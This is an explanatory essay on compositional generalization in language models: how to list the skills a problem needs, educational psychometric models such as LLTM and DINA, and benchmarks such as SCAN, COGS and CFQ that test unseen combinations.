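# Are hard problems new combinations of familiar skills?

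## What the claim says and what would make it true

On one simple account, a hard problem requires only skills its solver already has, but in a combination the solver has not met before. Solving such a problem is called compositional generalization. Philosophers and cognitive scientists first debated it as a question about human thought, and machine learning researchers now measure it in language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. These measurements help predict whether a model trained on easy problems will solve hard ones, but only for tasks where the account is true.

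*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of computer-generated mathematics, illustrates a new combination with three problems. The first two each use one skill from school mathematics. One is to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of 21385 and 2961, the largest whole number that divides both. The usual method, Euclid's algorithm, divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder, 658. It then divides 2961 by 658 and keeps the remainder, 329, which divides 658 exactly, so the GCD is 329. The other problem is to find the real roots of the polynomial −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240, the values of x at which it equals zero. They are 3, 5 and −4/9. A model practises both skills in training, but never together. The third problem then asks it to find the GCD of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4.

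The answer is x² + 1, and a solver can find it in at least two ways. One is to factor the polynomials into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4) and read off the shared factor. Another is to run Euclid's algorithm on polynomials instead of numbers. Dividing the first polynomial by the second leaves a remainder of 4x³ − x² + 4x − 1, dividing the second by that remainder leaves a multiple of x² + 1, and the next division is exact. This takes three divisions, the same number as for 21385 and 2961.

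A skill is a reusable ability that one can name, test alone and use in many tasks, such as finding the GCD of two integers. A combination is the set of skills a task needs and the way the output of one feeds into another. The two routes to x² + 1 are different combinations because factoring produces two lists of factors to compare, while Euclid's algorithm uses each remainder in the next division. The number k is how many skills a task requires at once. In this example, k is 2 if the skills are "GCD" and "roots", and higher if one counts polynomial division and arithmetic with fractions separately, so a value of k is hard to interpret without the list of skills counted. Coverage is the record of which skills and combinations the training data contain. In the example, the data contain both skills but not their combination, so the combination is unseen.

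### Three ways to get harder

Finding the greatest common divisor of two forty-digit numbers is harder than finding that of 21385 and 2961. Euclid's algorithm may need dozens of rounds instead of three, but every round uses the same steps. Length generalization is success on tasks that repeat known steps more times than any training task did.

Finding the GCD of two polynomials is harder in another way. It may take no more steps than the integer problem, but the solver has to combine steps from two skills.

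The equation x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, also from the benchmark, is harder because neither practice nor recombining familiar skills is enough to solve it. A model that has practised on polynomial roots will have learned to list the possible rational roots and try each one. Here the candidates are ±1, ±2 and ±4, and all of them fail. The substitution x = t − 2/t works because it turns the equation into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, a quadratic in t⁵. A solver who has never learned to look for such a substitution lacks the necessary strategy, however carefully they test candidates. Sun and colleagues call the three cases exploratory, compositional and transformative, adapting the philosopher Margaret Boden's typology of creativity.

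Only results about new combinations are evidence about compositional generalization, and many tests mix them with results about longer problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separate the two with Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must build a target number from a few given numbers. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The basic skill is applying one arithmetic operator. They test length by training on puzzles with three or four numbers and testing on puzzles with five or six. They test combination by keeping the puzzle size fixed and removing from training every puzzle whose solution has the form A/B + C or extends it to four numbers, so the model still practises division and addition but never in that arrangement.

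The line between a new combination and a new skill is less clear. One could describe the substitution x = t − 2/t as a combination of elementary algebraic moves, and every solution is a combination of something if it is broken into small enough steps. Described that way, the account of difficulty fits every problem and so predicts nothing. It can predict something only if someone lists the skills before seeing whether the model succeeds.

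### Five conditions to check

For a given model and task, the account leads one to expect success when all of these hold:

1. Someone can list the skills the task needs.
2. The training data contain each of those skills.
3. The model is reliable at each skill on its own.
4. The training data do not contain the combination.
5. The model can find the right combination and carry it out.

Listing the skills for the polynomial problem takes care, because the training question is about finding real roots, whereas the skill is listed in the benchmark as factoring polynomials. The two polynomials share the factor x² + 1, which has no real root. A model that looks only for real roots gets 1 for one polynomial and 2 and −2 for the other, and wrongly concludes that they share no factor, even though it has made no mistake in either practised skill. Whether training covered factoring depends on how the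 model solved the root problems. The textbook method involves factoring the polynomial, but a model could also find the roots by trial.

Sun and colleagues require each skill in the combined task to have its own training problems, a sensible rule they call complete skill coverage. A researcher who generates all the training data can enforce it, but someone judging a large language model usually can't, because the model has already been trained on much of the internet. That earlier training also undermines the claim that a combination is unseen. Algebra textbooks explain the GCD of polynomials, so a model that gets it right may be recalling the method instead of assembling it from separate skills. Park and colleagues checked for such exposure and found that their model could already write solutions of the held-out form before they began training it. The combinations were missing from the data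 they trained it on, but may have been in the model's earlier training data.

A model's reliability on each skill must be measured separately, because a high overall score can hide a weakness in one skill. Leading models of early 2025 scored about 95% on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. But *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found that several models of that generation named the first of two events more than 85% of the time when a question asked for the second. If such a model fails a task that involves ordering events, the failure is not evidence about combining skills.

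That leaves finding the combination and carrying it out, which Countdown illustrates most clearly. The untrained model of Park and colleagues could produce every held-out form of solution, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed it. They interpret this as little or no ability to identify when a form applies. This ability is skill selection, working out which skills a problem needs when the problem does not state them. Skill selection could reasonably count as a skill itself, in which case the model failed because it lacked a skill, and the account of difficulty survives. But skill selection would then have to be on the list of skills from the start, because an account that can add a missing skill after every failure can never be shown to be wrong.

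A judge can examine the first four conditions before running the model on any hard problems. Studies of compositional generalization are meant to help predict whether the model will also find and execute the combination.

### An argument from 1988

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn gave the best-known statement of the expectation that someone who has the parts will also have the combinations. They pointed out that any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John, and they called this property systematicity. Someone who learned English by memorizing an enormous phrase book would lack it, because they could memorize any entry without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn noted that vocabulary does work like the phrase book, since a person can know the word "cat" without knowing the phrase "deciduous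 conifer". Their argument therefore applies only to new combinations of known parts, much as the account of difficulty does.

They argued that this is because thoughts, like sentences, have structure. The thought that John loves the girl and the thought that the girl loves John consist of the same pieces, so a mind that can form one can form the other. The neural networks of the day had no such structure. In their example, one unit stands for "P and Q and R" and another for "P and Q". A designer can connect both units to the conclusion P, or just one of them, and the network runs equally well either way. Such an architecture, they wrote, "tolerates gaps in cognitive capacities". They concluded that the human mind, which seems to have no such gaps, is not a network of this kind at the level of thought.

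They accepted that a designer could build a systematic network, and that a network could implement a structured system of symbols. But they doubted that anything about networks makes them systematic as a matter of course. Current language models don't give each thought a unit of its own, so the argument does not apply to them unchanged. It still seems right, though, that showing a model has the parts isn't enough to show it can combine them, and that somebody has to test whether it can. Researchers have tested this with benchmarks such as SCAN, a set of artificial commands that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018.

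### Easy problems are the ones people can label

The claim matters in practice because training a model depends on someone or something knowing what is correct. The model learns either from examples with correct answers or from rewards for correct results. People judge correctness well for easy problems and less well for hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that people who have physics doctorates or are studying for them can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialized physics questions wrong.

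Published benchmarks show something similar. In a sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, Vendrow and colleagues list 26 badly posed questions and one wrong answer, or 9%, although their text puts the error rate at 5%. FrontierMath consists of problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours. The June 2026 update described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, even though experts had vetted the problems. The two checks were done differently, so the gap is only a rough indication. Errors also don't rise steadily with difficulty, since Vendrow and colleagues found just 2 bad questions among 270 in high-school mathematics.

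If models trained on easy problems went on to solve hard ones, much of this trouble would go away. That is easy-to-hard generalization, and Hase and colleagues gave an early and optimistic report of it. They compared a model's accuracy on hard questions after three treatments: no training, training on easy questions and training on hard ones. Their measure is the share of the benefit of hard training that easy training delivers,

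(Easy − Untrained) / (Hard − Untrained).

If a model scores 50% on hard questions before any extra training, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones, easy training achieves 80% of the gain from hard training. Across four sets of questions, this figure was usually between 70% and 100%. A model with a high figure can still get many hard questions wrong, as the one in this example does with 42% of them. The paper's preferred explanation is that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining. If so, the model had the skills, and perhaps the combinations too, before it was trained on the easy questions.

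Other findings are mixed. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that a grader trained on easier competition problems could guide a second model through harder ones, and that this beat ordinary training on problems of every level. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on small instances improved results on large ones with every method except plain imitation of worked answers, though accuracy fell as the instances grew. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They ranked the questions in six benchmarks by how thousands of models had done on them, divided each ranking into ten levels, trained on one level at a time and tested on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels, and across a wide gap it sometimes left the model worse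 than no training.

These studies disagree partly because they mean different things by "hard". Kordi and colleagues blame the use of human judgements of difficulty, which match poorly with what models find difficult. For example, the number of reasoning steps in a solution correlates with difficulty for models at 0.49 on GSM8K but at −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Another reason is probably that a "hard" question in these experiments may repeat known steps, combine known skills or need a skill that no easy question teaches. The studies report one score for the mixture, so readers can't tell which of these a model managed. Larger instances of the same puzzle mostly require repetition, while moving from high-school to college science questions surely requires some new knowledge.

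Some tasks will have no score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers using AI agents to research the safety of more capable AI. Much of that work consists of judgements that people get systematically wrong, so one option is to train the agents on related tasks that people can check. The developers then have to predict how well the training will transfer to the real task, because they cannot reliably grade it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will become good at designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. By the five conditions, this looks doubtful from the outset, because designing such an experiment includes noticing what the existing tests fail to measure, and predicting their results does not obviously teach that.

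## How to list the skills a problem needs

Whether predicting test results prepares an agent to design an experiment depends on which skills one thinks the design requires, and two careful people could list different ones. Educational researchers have faced this problem for decades, because teachers want to know which skills a pupil lacks as well as how many questions the pupil got right. They have a standard way to write such lists and some ways to check them.

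The standard way to list skills is in a table called a Q-matrix. Each row is a problem, each column is a skill, and a 1 marks a skill that the problem needs. For example, to solve 4 4/12 − 2 7/12, a pupil can borrow 1 from the 4 to get 3 16/12, subtract the whole numbers and fractions separately to get 1 9/12, and simplify the result to 1 3/4. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (Zhang, Jin and Xue, 2026) lists four skills for this problem: subtracting fractions, separating whole numbers from fractions, borrowing and simplifying. But a pupil can also avoid borrowing by first turning both numbers into improper fractions, which gives 52/12 − 31/12 = 21/12, or 1 3/4. A row therefore lists the skills for one method of solving a problem, and another method may need different skills.

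### Experts, language models and generators

Most skill lists in education come from experts, who take skills from textbooks and curricula or from their own solutions. The 101 language skills in the benchmark Skill-Mix also come from textbooks. For TIMSS, an international school test, a team of researchers and two teachers drew up a list of 23 skills. *Cognitive psychometric modelling of students' mathematics performance* (Stiff, 2025) adapted that list to 85 fourth-grade problems. Two other people checked the coding of 30 problems, and disagreements arose over only six entries. Experts know several methods for a problem and can define a skill precisely enough for someone else to recognise it. But their time is expensive, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, they rarely write down why they assigned a skill to a problem.

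A language model can do the same work in hours. *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs* (Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4 to name the skill behind each of 7,500 competition problems in the MATH dataset. GPT-4 produced about 5,000 names, then grouped similar ones into 117 skills. *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024) applied the same procedure to MATH and got 114 skills. It then used pairs drawn from most of these skills to create a harder set of questions called MATH².

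The labels seem useful. GPT-4 solved 53.9% of MATH when Didolkar and colleagues showed it worked examples with the same skill label as each new problem, compared with 50.3% when the examples shared only a topic, such as geometry. But each problem has only one label, so the labels cannot describe a problem as a combination of listed skills. Their list for the grade-school problems of GSM8K also contains both "multiplication and addition" and "addition and multiplication", which are the same combination of two skills listed twice.

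*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to list every skill needed for each of 9,523 problems from five benchmarks, with an average of 2.9 skills per problem. The researchers merged the names into 100 skills, and three annotators then judged whether the problems needed the skills assigned to them. At least two of the three accepted 83.6% of a sample of 780 assignments, but this figure doesn't measure how often the model left out a skill that a problem needed. Omissions are the worse mistake for predicting success, because a problem that looks like a new combination of familiar skills may be impossible for a solver who lacks one unlisted skill.

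Comparing a skill list with one made by experts can reveal omissions, if the experts are right. Zhang and colleagues had four language models assign four skills to 11 fraction problems, and the overlap with the expert list averaged 0.877, where 1 is complete agreement. When the models instead solved each problem and labelled their steps, the overlap fell to 0.809, but a reviewer could see where each assignment came from. Lists that agreed equally well with the experts differed in how well they fitted the answers of 536 people, so agreement with experts is not enough to show that a list is right.

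Someone who writes a program to generate problems can avoid much of this by choosing the skills first. Sun and colleagues did this for their benchmark. *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* (Loe, Sun and colleagues, 2018) does the same for number series, using five mental operations. One is noticing that two series alternate, as in 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, 6, 4, 8, which continues with 5 and 10. Another is noticing that the gaps between numbers change in a regular way, as in 1, 2, 4, 7, 11. The series 2, 15, 4, 17, 7, 19, 11, 21, 16 requires both, and its next two numbers are 23 and 22.

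Generating problems from chosen operations gives the clearest record of which problems need which combination. But the series built from these five operations also require arithmetic, which is not one of the five, and a solver may take a route the designer did not foresee. The larger drawback is that nobody can generate a typical research problem this way, so experts, a language model or both have to list the skills for the tasks people most want to predict.

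### Do the skills explain which problems are hard?

A good list should help to explain why some problems are harder than others. The linear logistic test model (LLTM), which the psychologist Gerhard Fischer introduced in the early 1970s, turns this into a calculation. It starts from a formula for the chance that a person of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty β:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ)).

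When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The LLTM then requires each problem's difficulty to be a weighted sum of the difficulties of its skills:

β = q₁η₁ + q₂η₂ + … + c.

Here q₁ is the problem's entry for the first skill in the Q-matrix, usually 0 or 1, η₁ is the difficulty that skill adds to any problem, and c is a constant that sets the zero of the scale. In one of Stiff's analyses, reasoning about proportions added 1.26 to a problem's difficulty and carrying out a computation added 0.83. A pupil with a 50% chance of solving a problem would therefore have a 22% chance of solving a similar one that also involved proportions, and an 11% chance if it required a computation as well.

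The formula gives each person a single ability, so it cannot represent someone who is good at fractions and bad at geometry, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes. A high enough ability also makes up for any difficulty. The DINA model (deterministic inputs, noisy "and" gate) is stricter and closer to the account of hard problems. It represents a person by the set of skills they have, and they need every skill the problem requires. *A Semi-supervised Learning Method for Q-Matrix Specification* gives the formula as

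P(correct) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η),

where η is 1 if the person has all the required skills and 0 otherwise, s is the chance of slipping and g is the chance of guessing correctly. If s is 10% and g is 20%, someone with all four fraction skills solves the subtraction above 90% of the time. Someone with three of them solves it 20% of the time, and so does someone with none.

Researchers now also fit DINA to language models' benchmark results, as in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026). But DINA's formula has no term for the difficulty of combining skills. If a model is reliable at each skill alone but fails a third of the problems that need all of them, DINA can only represent this as a slip rate of one third. Comparing slip rates on single-skill and combined problems would be a crude way to measure how much difficulty combining skills adds.

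The LLTM has the longer record of results on whether skill lists explain difficulty. Stiff used the answers of about 20,000 pupils in six English-speaking countries to compare the TIMSS organisers' categories with the list adapted from the 23 skills. Baghaei and Hohensinn (2017), in *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model*, re-examined two expert lists for English tests and also tried thousands of random ones. The difficulties implied by the random lists had a surprisingly high average correlation with the real ones, 0.50 to 0.55, so they explained more than a quarter of the variation.

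This happens because any set of adjustable weights fits a small number of problems fairly well. In ordinary regression, p random skills explain about p/(n − 1) of the variation among n problems. The last column of the table is calculated with this rule, counting only the weights that are free to vary.

| Test | Problems | Skills | Difficulty explained | Expected from a random list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
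| School mathematics, broad categories (Stiff) | 85 | 6 | 27% | 5% |
| School mathematics, finer categories (Stiff) | 85 | 13 | 34% | 13% |
| School mathematics, adapted expert list (Stiff) | 85 | 19 | 42% | 21% |
| English reading (Baghaei and Hohensinn) | 17 | 5 | 52% | 31% |
| English listening (Baghaei and Hohensinn) | 23 | 6 | 72% | 27% |
| Number series (Loe and colleagues) | 49 | 5 | 69% | 10–50% |

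The result for number series is a range because the 49 problems came from only 11 templates, and problems from the same template need the same skills. The reading list explains 52% of the variation, but about one in twenty random lists did as well or better. In school mathematics, the best of the three lists explains less than half of the variation, although *Validation of the Item-Attribute Matrix in TIMSS-Mathematics* reports that other lists explain most of it. Lists tend to explain more of the variation on narrow tests, and in *Mental Rotation Performance* six features of the problems explain 81%. Competition and research mathematics are broader than any of these tests, so a list for them will probably leave a lot unexplained.

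All these figures also concern people. Kordi and colleagues found that different problems are often difficult for people and for language models, so anyone who borrows a list of skills from education should refit it to models' answers.

### How big is a skill?

The main danger in listing skills is choosing ones of the wrong size. Engineers can build the circuits for any program out of one kind of logic gate, called NAND, which outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. A very small neural network can learn that gate. If it counts as a skill, every program is a combination of familiar skills, and calling a problem a new combination of them doesn't explain why it is hard.

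Dividing a list of skills into smaller ones shifts the difficulty from having the skills to finding the right combination, without changing how hard the problem is. Suppose a solution has three steps, each drawn from a list of 100 skills. That gives a million possible sequences. If each step instead consists of ten smaller steps, each drawn from a list of ten operations, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences.

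Very large skills fail for the opposite reason. If each skill covers the whole solution of one problem and hardly occurs elsewhere, every hard problem needs a new skill. Didolkar and colleagues compare their 5,000 original labels to overfitting, which means fitting a formula so closely to known cases that it is useless for others. The LLTM has the same limit, because with one skill per problem it reproduces every difficulty exactly without explaining why any problem is hard.

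One of the paper's examples, a competition problem, shows how much depends on how the skills are listed. A triangle's area and perimeter are the same number, and the solver must find the radius r of the inscribed circle, which touches all three sides. A model might have been trained on areas, tangents and equations but never on an inscribed circle.

One could list two skills for this problem: knowing that a triangle's area is ½ × r × perimeter, where r is the radius of the inscribed circle, and solving an equation. Since the area equals the perimeter, ½ × r must be 1, so r is 2. The model was not trained on the formula, so by this list the problem needs a new skill, and we would expect the model to fail.

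A more detailed list has four skills. The solver cuts the triangle into three smaller ones by drawing lines from the centre of the circle to the corners (cutting up a figure and adding the areas). Each smaller triangle has a side of the original as its base, and its height is r because a radius meets a tangent at a right angle. Its area is half of r times that side (the area of a triangle), so the three areas add up to ½ × r × perimeter, and the solver finishes with the same equation as before. The model has practised all four skills, so under this list the problem is an unseen combination with k = 4, and the model may well succeed.

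The model, its training and the problem have not changed. The verdict changes again under GPT-4's final label, "understanding of triangles", because the model has that skill and there is nothing to combine. The four-skill list is also incomplete, since none of its skills covers drawing lines to the corners. One could add "drawing extra lines that create familiar shapes" as a fifth skill, but it would need its own test on other problems.

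How broadly each skill is defined also changes k. When Arda and colleagues merged 13,276 skill names into 100 groups, the average number of skills per problem fell from 2.9 to 1.5. If the listed skills are so general that nearly every model has them, a missing skill can rarely explain a failure. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as verification and backtracking, and reports that nearly all of them appear in models' written reasoning. The models differed from people in when and how they used these elements.

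Research on learning offers one way to check whether a skill label has a sensible size. Researchers in that field call the entries of a Q-matrix knowledge components, and the formulas in *Logistic Knowledge Tracing* (2020) predict a pupil's answers partly from how much the pupil has practised each component. *Deep knowledge tracing with learning curves* restates a classic finding that the error rate after X rounds of practice is roughly aX^(−b), where a reflects the difficulty of the skill and b the speed of learning. If a is 40% and b is 0.5, the error rate falls to 20% by the fourth round and 10% by the sixteenth.

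If a label names a single skill, errors should keep falling along a learning curve even as the problems vary. If errors jump back up when a new type of problem appears, the label probably covers more than one skill. "Understanding of triangles" would surely fail this test, because practice with the angles of a triangle does little to help with problems about inscribed circles. To test a label with a language model, one can train the model on some of the problems under that label and see whether it improves on the rest.

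### What to demand of a list

A researcher who had already seen the model's result on the triangle could pick whichever list of skills fitted it, so the list must be written before the model is tested. Smaller adjustments to the list have a similar effect. Stiff dropped or merged skills that fewer than three of the 85 problems needed, which is reasonable but fits the list a little more closely to the test.

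Each skill must also be testable on its own. For example, one can ask for the area of a triangle or the GCD of two integers without testing much else. Backtracking is a poor candidate for the list because it only happens as part of solving a problem.

The most demanding test of a skill list is predicting results on problems that were not used to make it. Arda and colleagues used their 100 skills and the answers of 3,811 language models to predict answers to questions they had held back. Given a correct and an incorrect answer, their method assigned the higher chance of success to the correct one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A rival method with hundreds of unnamed dimensions achieved 75%, so naming the skills reduced accuracy somewhat. Not all of the 72% is due to the list, because the method also estimates difficulty from the wording of each question. To measure the list's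 own contribution, one could shuffle the skills among the questions, fit everything again and see how far the figure falls.

### Was the skill in the training data?

Even with a good list, we still need to know whether a model's training covered each skill. Developers of leading models keep most of their training data secret, so outsiders have to infer this. The nearest existing technique is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. It relies on models often assigning a higher probability to text they were trained on. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) notes that this signal is hard to isolate in large language models because their training data are vast and resemble the texts outside them. For example, a page about Euclid's algorithm that was not in the training data shares most of its phrases with pages that were. Measuring how often such a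 test is wrong is also hard, because it would require a copy of the model trained without the text.

Even a perfect test of this kind would establish only whether a particular text is in the training data, and we need to know whether the data covers a skill. Finding a particular page on Euclid's algorithm shows that the skill had some coverage, but failing to find it shows very little, because thousands of other pages teach the same method.

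It is usually better to test the skill directly. If a model finds the GCD of randomly chosen five-digit numbers 98% of the time, it has the skill, and where it learned the skill hardly matters for predicting success. The problems should be new, because models may remember published ones. *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* cites findings that many models scored lower on a fresh version of GSM8K, and that leading models did worse on recent Chinese university entrance exams than on older ones. A low score is less informative, because the model may lack the skill or the wording may have failed to bring it out. If a few worked examples in the prompt raise the score sharply, the wording is the more likely cause.

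It is much harder to show that a combination was absent from training, because a model may never produce a combination that was in its training data. Strong evidence requires either training a model from scratch on generated problems or using one whose developers publish all its training data. Even then, a search for "greatest common divisor of polynomials" will miss a worked solution that uses the method without naming it.

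## How to test a model on combinations it has not seen

Anyone who generates the training problems can choose which combinations to leave out. Researchers usually start with a set of parts and some rules for joining them. A program uses these to generate problems and records which parts and rules each one uses. The researchers then split the problems into a training set and a test set. Every part must appear in the training set, ideally about as often as in the test set, but the tested combinations must not. A random split of the same problems serves as a control. If a model fails on the random split, it has not learned the task, so its failure on unseen combinations is little evidence that it can't combine familiar parts.

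### SCAN: new commands from 13 words

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, applied this design to SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. The model must translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump left" becomes a left turn then a jump, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn then a jump, with the pair repeated four times. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat a command, while "and" or "after" joins two. Someone who understands "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" should also understand "jump twice".

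Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time and were then the standard choice for machine translation. On a random split with 80% of the commands in training, the best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. One network reached about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands, roughly 840. Most of this is easier than it looks, because even with 2% of the commands in training, every test command without "and" or "after" also occurred there, eight times on average. The network therefore mostly had to join two pieces it had already translated.

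The length split trains a network on commands that take up to 22 actions and tests it on commands that take 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. Part of the error came from ending its output at the wrong point, since the score rose to 60.2% when the researchers supplied the correct number of actions.

In the added-primitive split, the training data contains "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations. On longer test commands with "jump", the best network got 1.2% right. When "turn left" was the isolated command instead, the best score was 90.3%. Lake and Baroni think this is because "walk left" also produces a left turn, so the network was trained on that action in many sequences without the words "turn left". The jump action occurred in training only as the answer to "jump".

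Repeating "jump" on its own raised scores, but they stayed low even though it made up about a tenth of all training presentations. Variety helped much more. When the researchers added 8 different longer commands with "jump" to the training set, the network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right. With 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%.

A high average can also hide strange gaps. One network that did well on "turn left" could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Listing the errors by combination is therefore better than assuming that a score of 90% reflects a learned rule and some random slips.

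The "jump" test is arguably unfair, as Lake and Baroni admit, because a learner who has seen the word only on its own has little evidence that it works like "walk". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up by Loula and colleagues, who rearranged familiar words into new phrases such as "jump around right". The networks did considerably better, but Loula and colleagues still concluded that the networks had not learned to combine words systematically.

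### COGS: new roles and new sentence structures

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses sentences closer to ordinary English. The task is to translate each sentence into a logical formula. For example, "A cat smiled" becomes "cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)", which means that x₁ is a cat and x₂ is an event in which x₁ smiles. The 24,155 training examples have deliberate gaps, and the test set has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of gap.

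In 18 of the 21 cases, a familiar word appears in a new role. For example, the training set may contain "hedgehog" only as a subject, and the test uses it as an object. A verb such as "bless" appears only in the active voice in training and only in the passive in the test. The other three cases need a new sentence structure. In one, the training set has phrases that describe the object, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but none that describe the subject, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two have deeper nesting than the training sentences, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced".

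Kim and Linzen tested two recurrent networks and a Transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. All three scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences. On the 21 cases that required new combinations, the Transformer averaged 35%, and the recurrent networks 32% and 16%. Nearly all the successes came on sentences that used familiar words in new roles, and the Transformer was close to 100% at turning active verbs into passive ones. Accuracy was at or near zero on all three kinds of new structure. Showing each new word in 100 training examples instead of one improved accuracy on new roles but not on new structures.

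Two of those three cases test length generalization, because deeper nesting repeats a known step and makes the outputs longer. In 90% of the errors on nested sentences, the model stopped too early. Only "The cake on the table burned" combines familiar structures in a new way.

A model could score 18/21, or 86%, on COGS by handling every new role and no new structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the word cases as learning to fill fixed templates, which is mostly what that 86% would measure.

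### CFQ: how new is a combination?

A test question can mix familiar and new combinations, so it helps to measure how far a test set departs from the training set. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues introduced such a measure in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), along with CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions about films, people and companies. The model translates each question into a database query. The parts, which they call atoms, are the 443 rules that generate the questions and queries. The combinations, which they call compounds, are groups of rules that apply together.

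Let pᵢ be the share of item i in the training set and qᵢ its share in the test set. The atom divergence, summed over all atoms, is

D_A = 1 − Σ pᵢ^0.5 × qᵢ^0.5,

and the compound divergence, summed over all compounds, is

D_C = 1 − Σ pᵢ^0.1 × qᵢ^0.9.

Atom divergence and compound divergence are both 0 when the training and test sets have identical shares and 1 when they have nothing in common. A good test of unseen combinations has low atom divergence and high compound divergence.

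Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions are "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Each set uses the same seven atoms once: two question forms, two verbs and three names. Each atom's share is 1/7 in both sets, so the sum is 1 and the atom divergence is 0. To keep the example small, we count only one kind of compound, a question form paired with a verb. Training has who–direct and did–produce, and the test has who–produce and did–direct. No pair occurs in both sets, so every term in the sum is zero and the compound divergence is 1.

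Now suppose that the two tested pairs make up 5% of the training questions each, and the original pairs 45% each. The compound divergence becomes

1 − 2 × 0.05^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 ≈ 0.21.

With exponents of 0.5, it would be 0.68. Keysers and colleagues chose 0.1 because whether a compound occurs in training matters more than how often. Their full method counts many kinds of compound and gives less weight to those that nearly always occur inside a larger one.

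A program builds each split by adding questions to the training or test set one at a time, choosing each to keep both divergences near their targets. On CFQ, the most demanding splits have a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of 0.02. Three networks scored 97–99% on random splits but only 15–19% on these, even with about 96,000 training questions. On SCAN, splits built the same way lowered scores from nearly 100% to between 1% and 6%.

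Accuracy also fell steadily between these extremes. Compound divergence explained 81–88% of the variation in accuracy across CFQ splits, while the difference in length between training and test explained 11–22%. Compound divergence is therefore a useful warning sign for anyone who has the training data, but outsiders rarely have that data for a commercial language model.

### What raised the scores

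Some of the early failures came from how researchers had trained the networks. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) changed basic settings in standard Transformers. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) and *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) used large pretrained models to solve each problem in steps. The table gives the best average score from each approach.

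| Test | First results | Changed training settings | Stepwise prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length split | 21% | 20% | 99.7% |
| COGS | 35% | 81% | 99.2% |
| CFQ, highest compound divergence | 19% | 20% | 95% |

The gain on COGS came largely from training for longer. Kim and Linzen had stopped training when the model's results on a set of ordinary sentences no longer improved. But nearly any model gets those sentences right, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to when it will handle unseen combinations. Removing this stopping rule alone raised accuracy from 35% to 65%. In the original set-up, changing the number that sets the random starting point from 1 to 2 cut accuracy to 2.5%, so a single training run can be badly misleading. Csordás and colleagues recommend a separate development set with unseen combinations of its own, so that researchers don't tune their models on the final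 test.

*ReCOGS* (2023) found that scores on COGS depend strongly on incidental details of the notation used for the answers, although these details have nothing to do with whether a model understands the sentence. Drozdov and colleagues used a simpler notation without variables, so their 99.2% isn't strictly comparable with the original 35%.

Stepwise prompting first has the model break a command into smaller ones. For example, the model splits "look around right thrice and walk twice" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates these in order and can use each answer in the next. The SCAN prompts contained 8 examples of splitting a command and 14 of translating one. The model scored 99.7% on the length split with both sets of examples, and 16.2% with only the translation examples.

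The model could carry out the combination once it had a plan, but people had designed the planning method. The researchers also chose the translation examples to cover the meaning of every SCAN command. CFQ and COGS took more work, because their sentences are harder to split and the translation of a phrase can depend on its context. Drozdov and colleagues wrote a series of prompts for finding clauses and phrases, and a program then picked relevant examples for each sentence.

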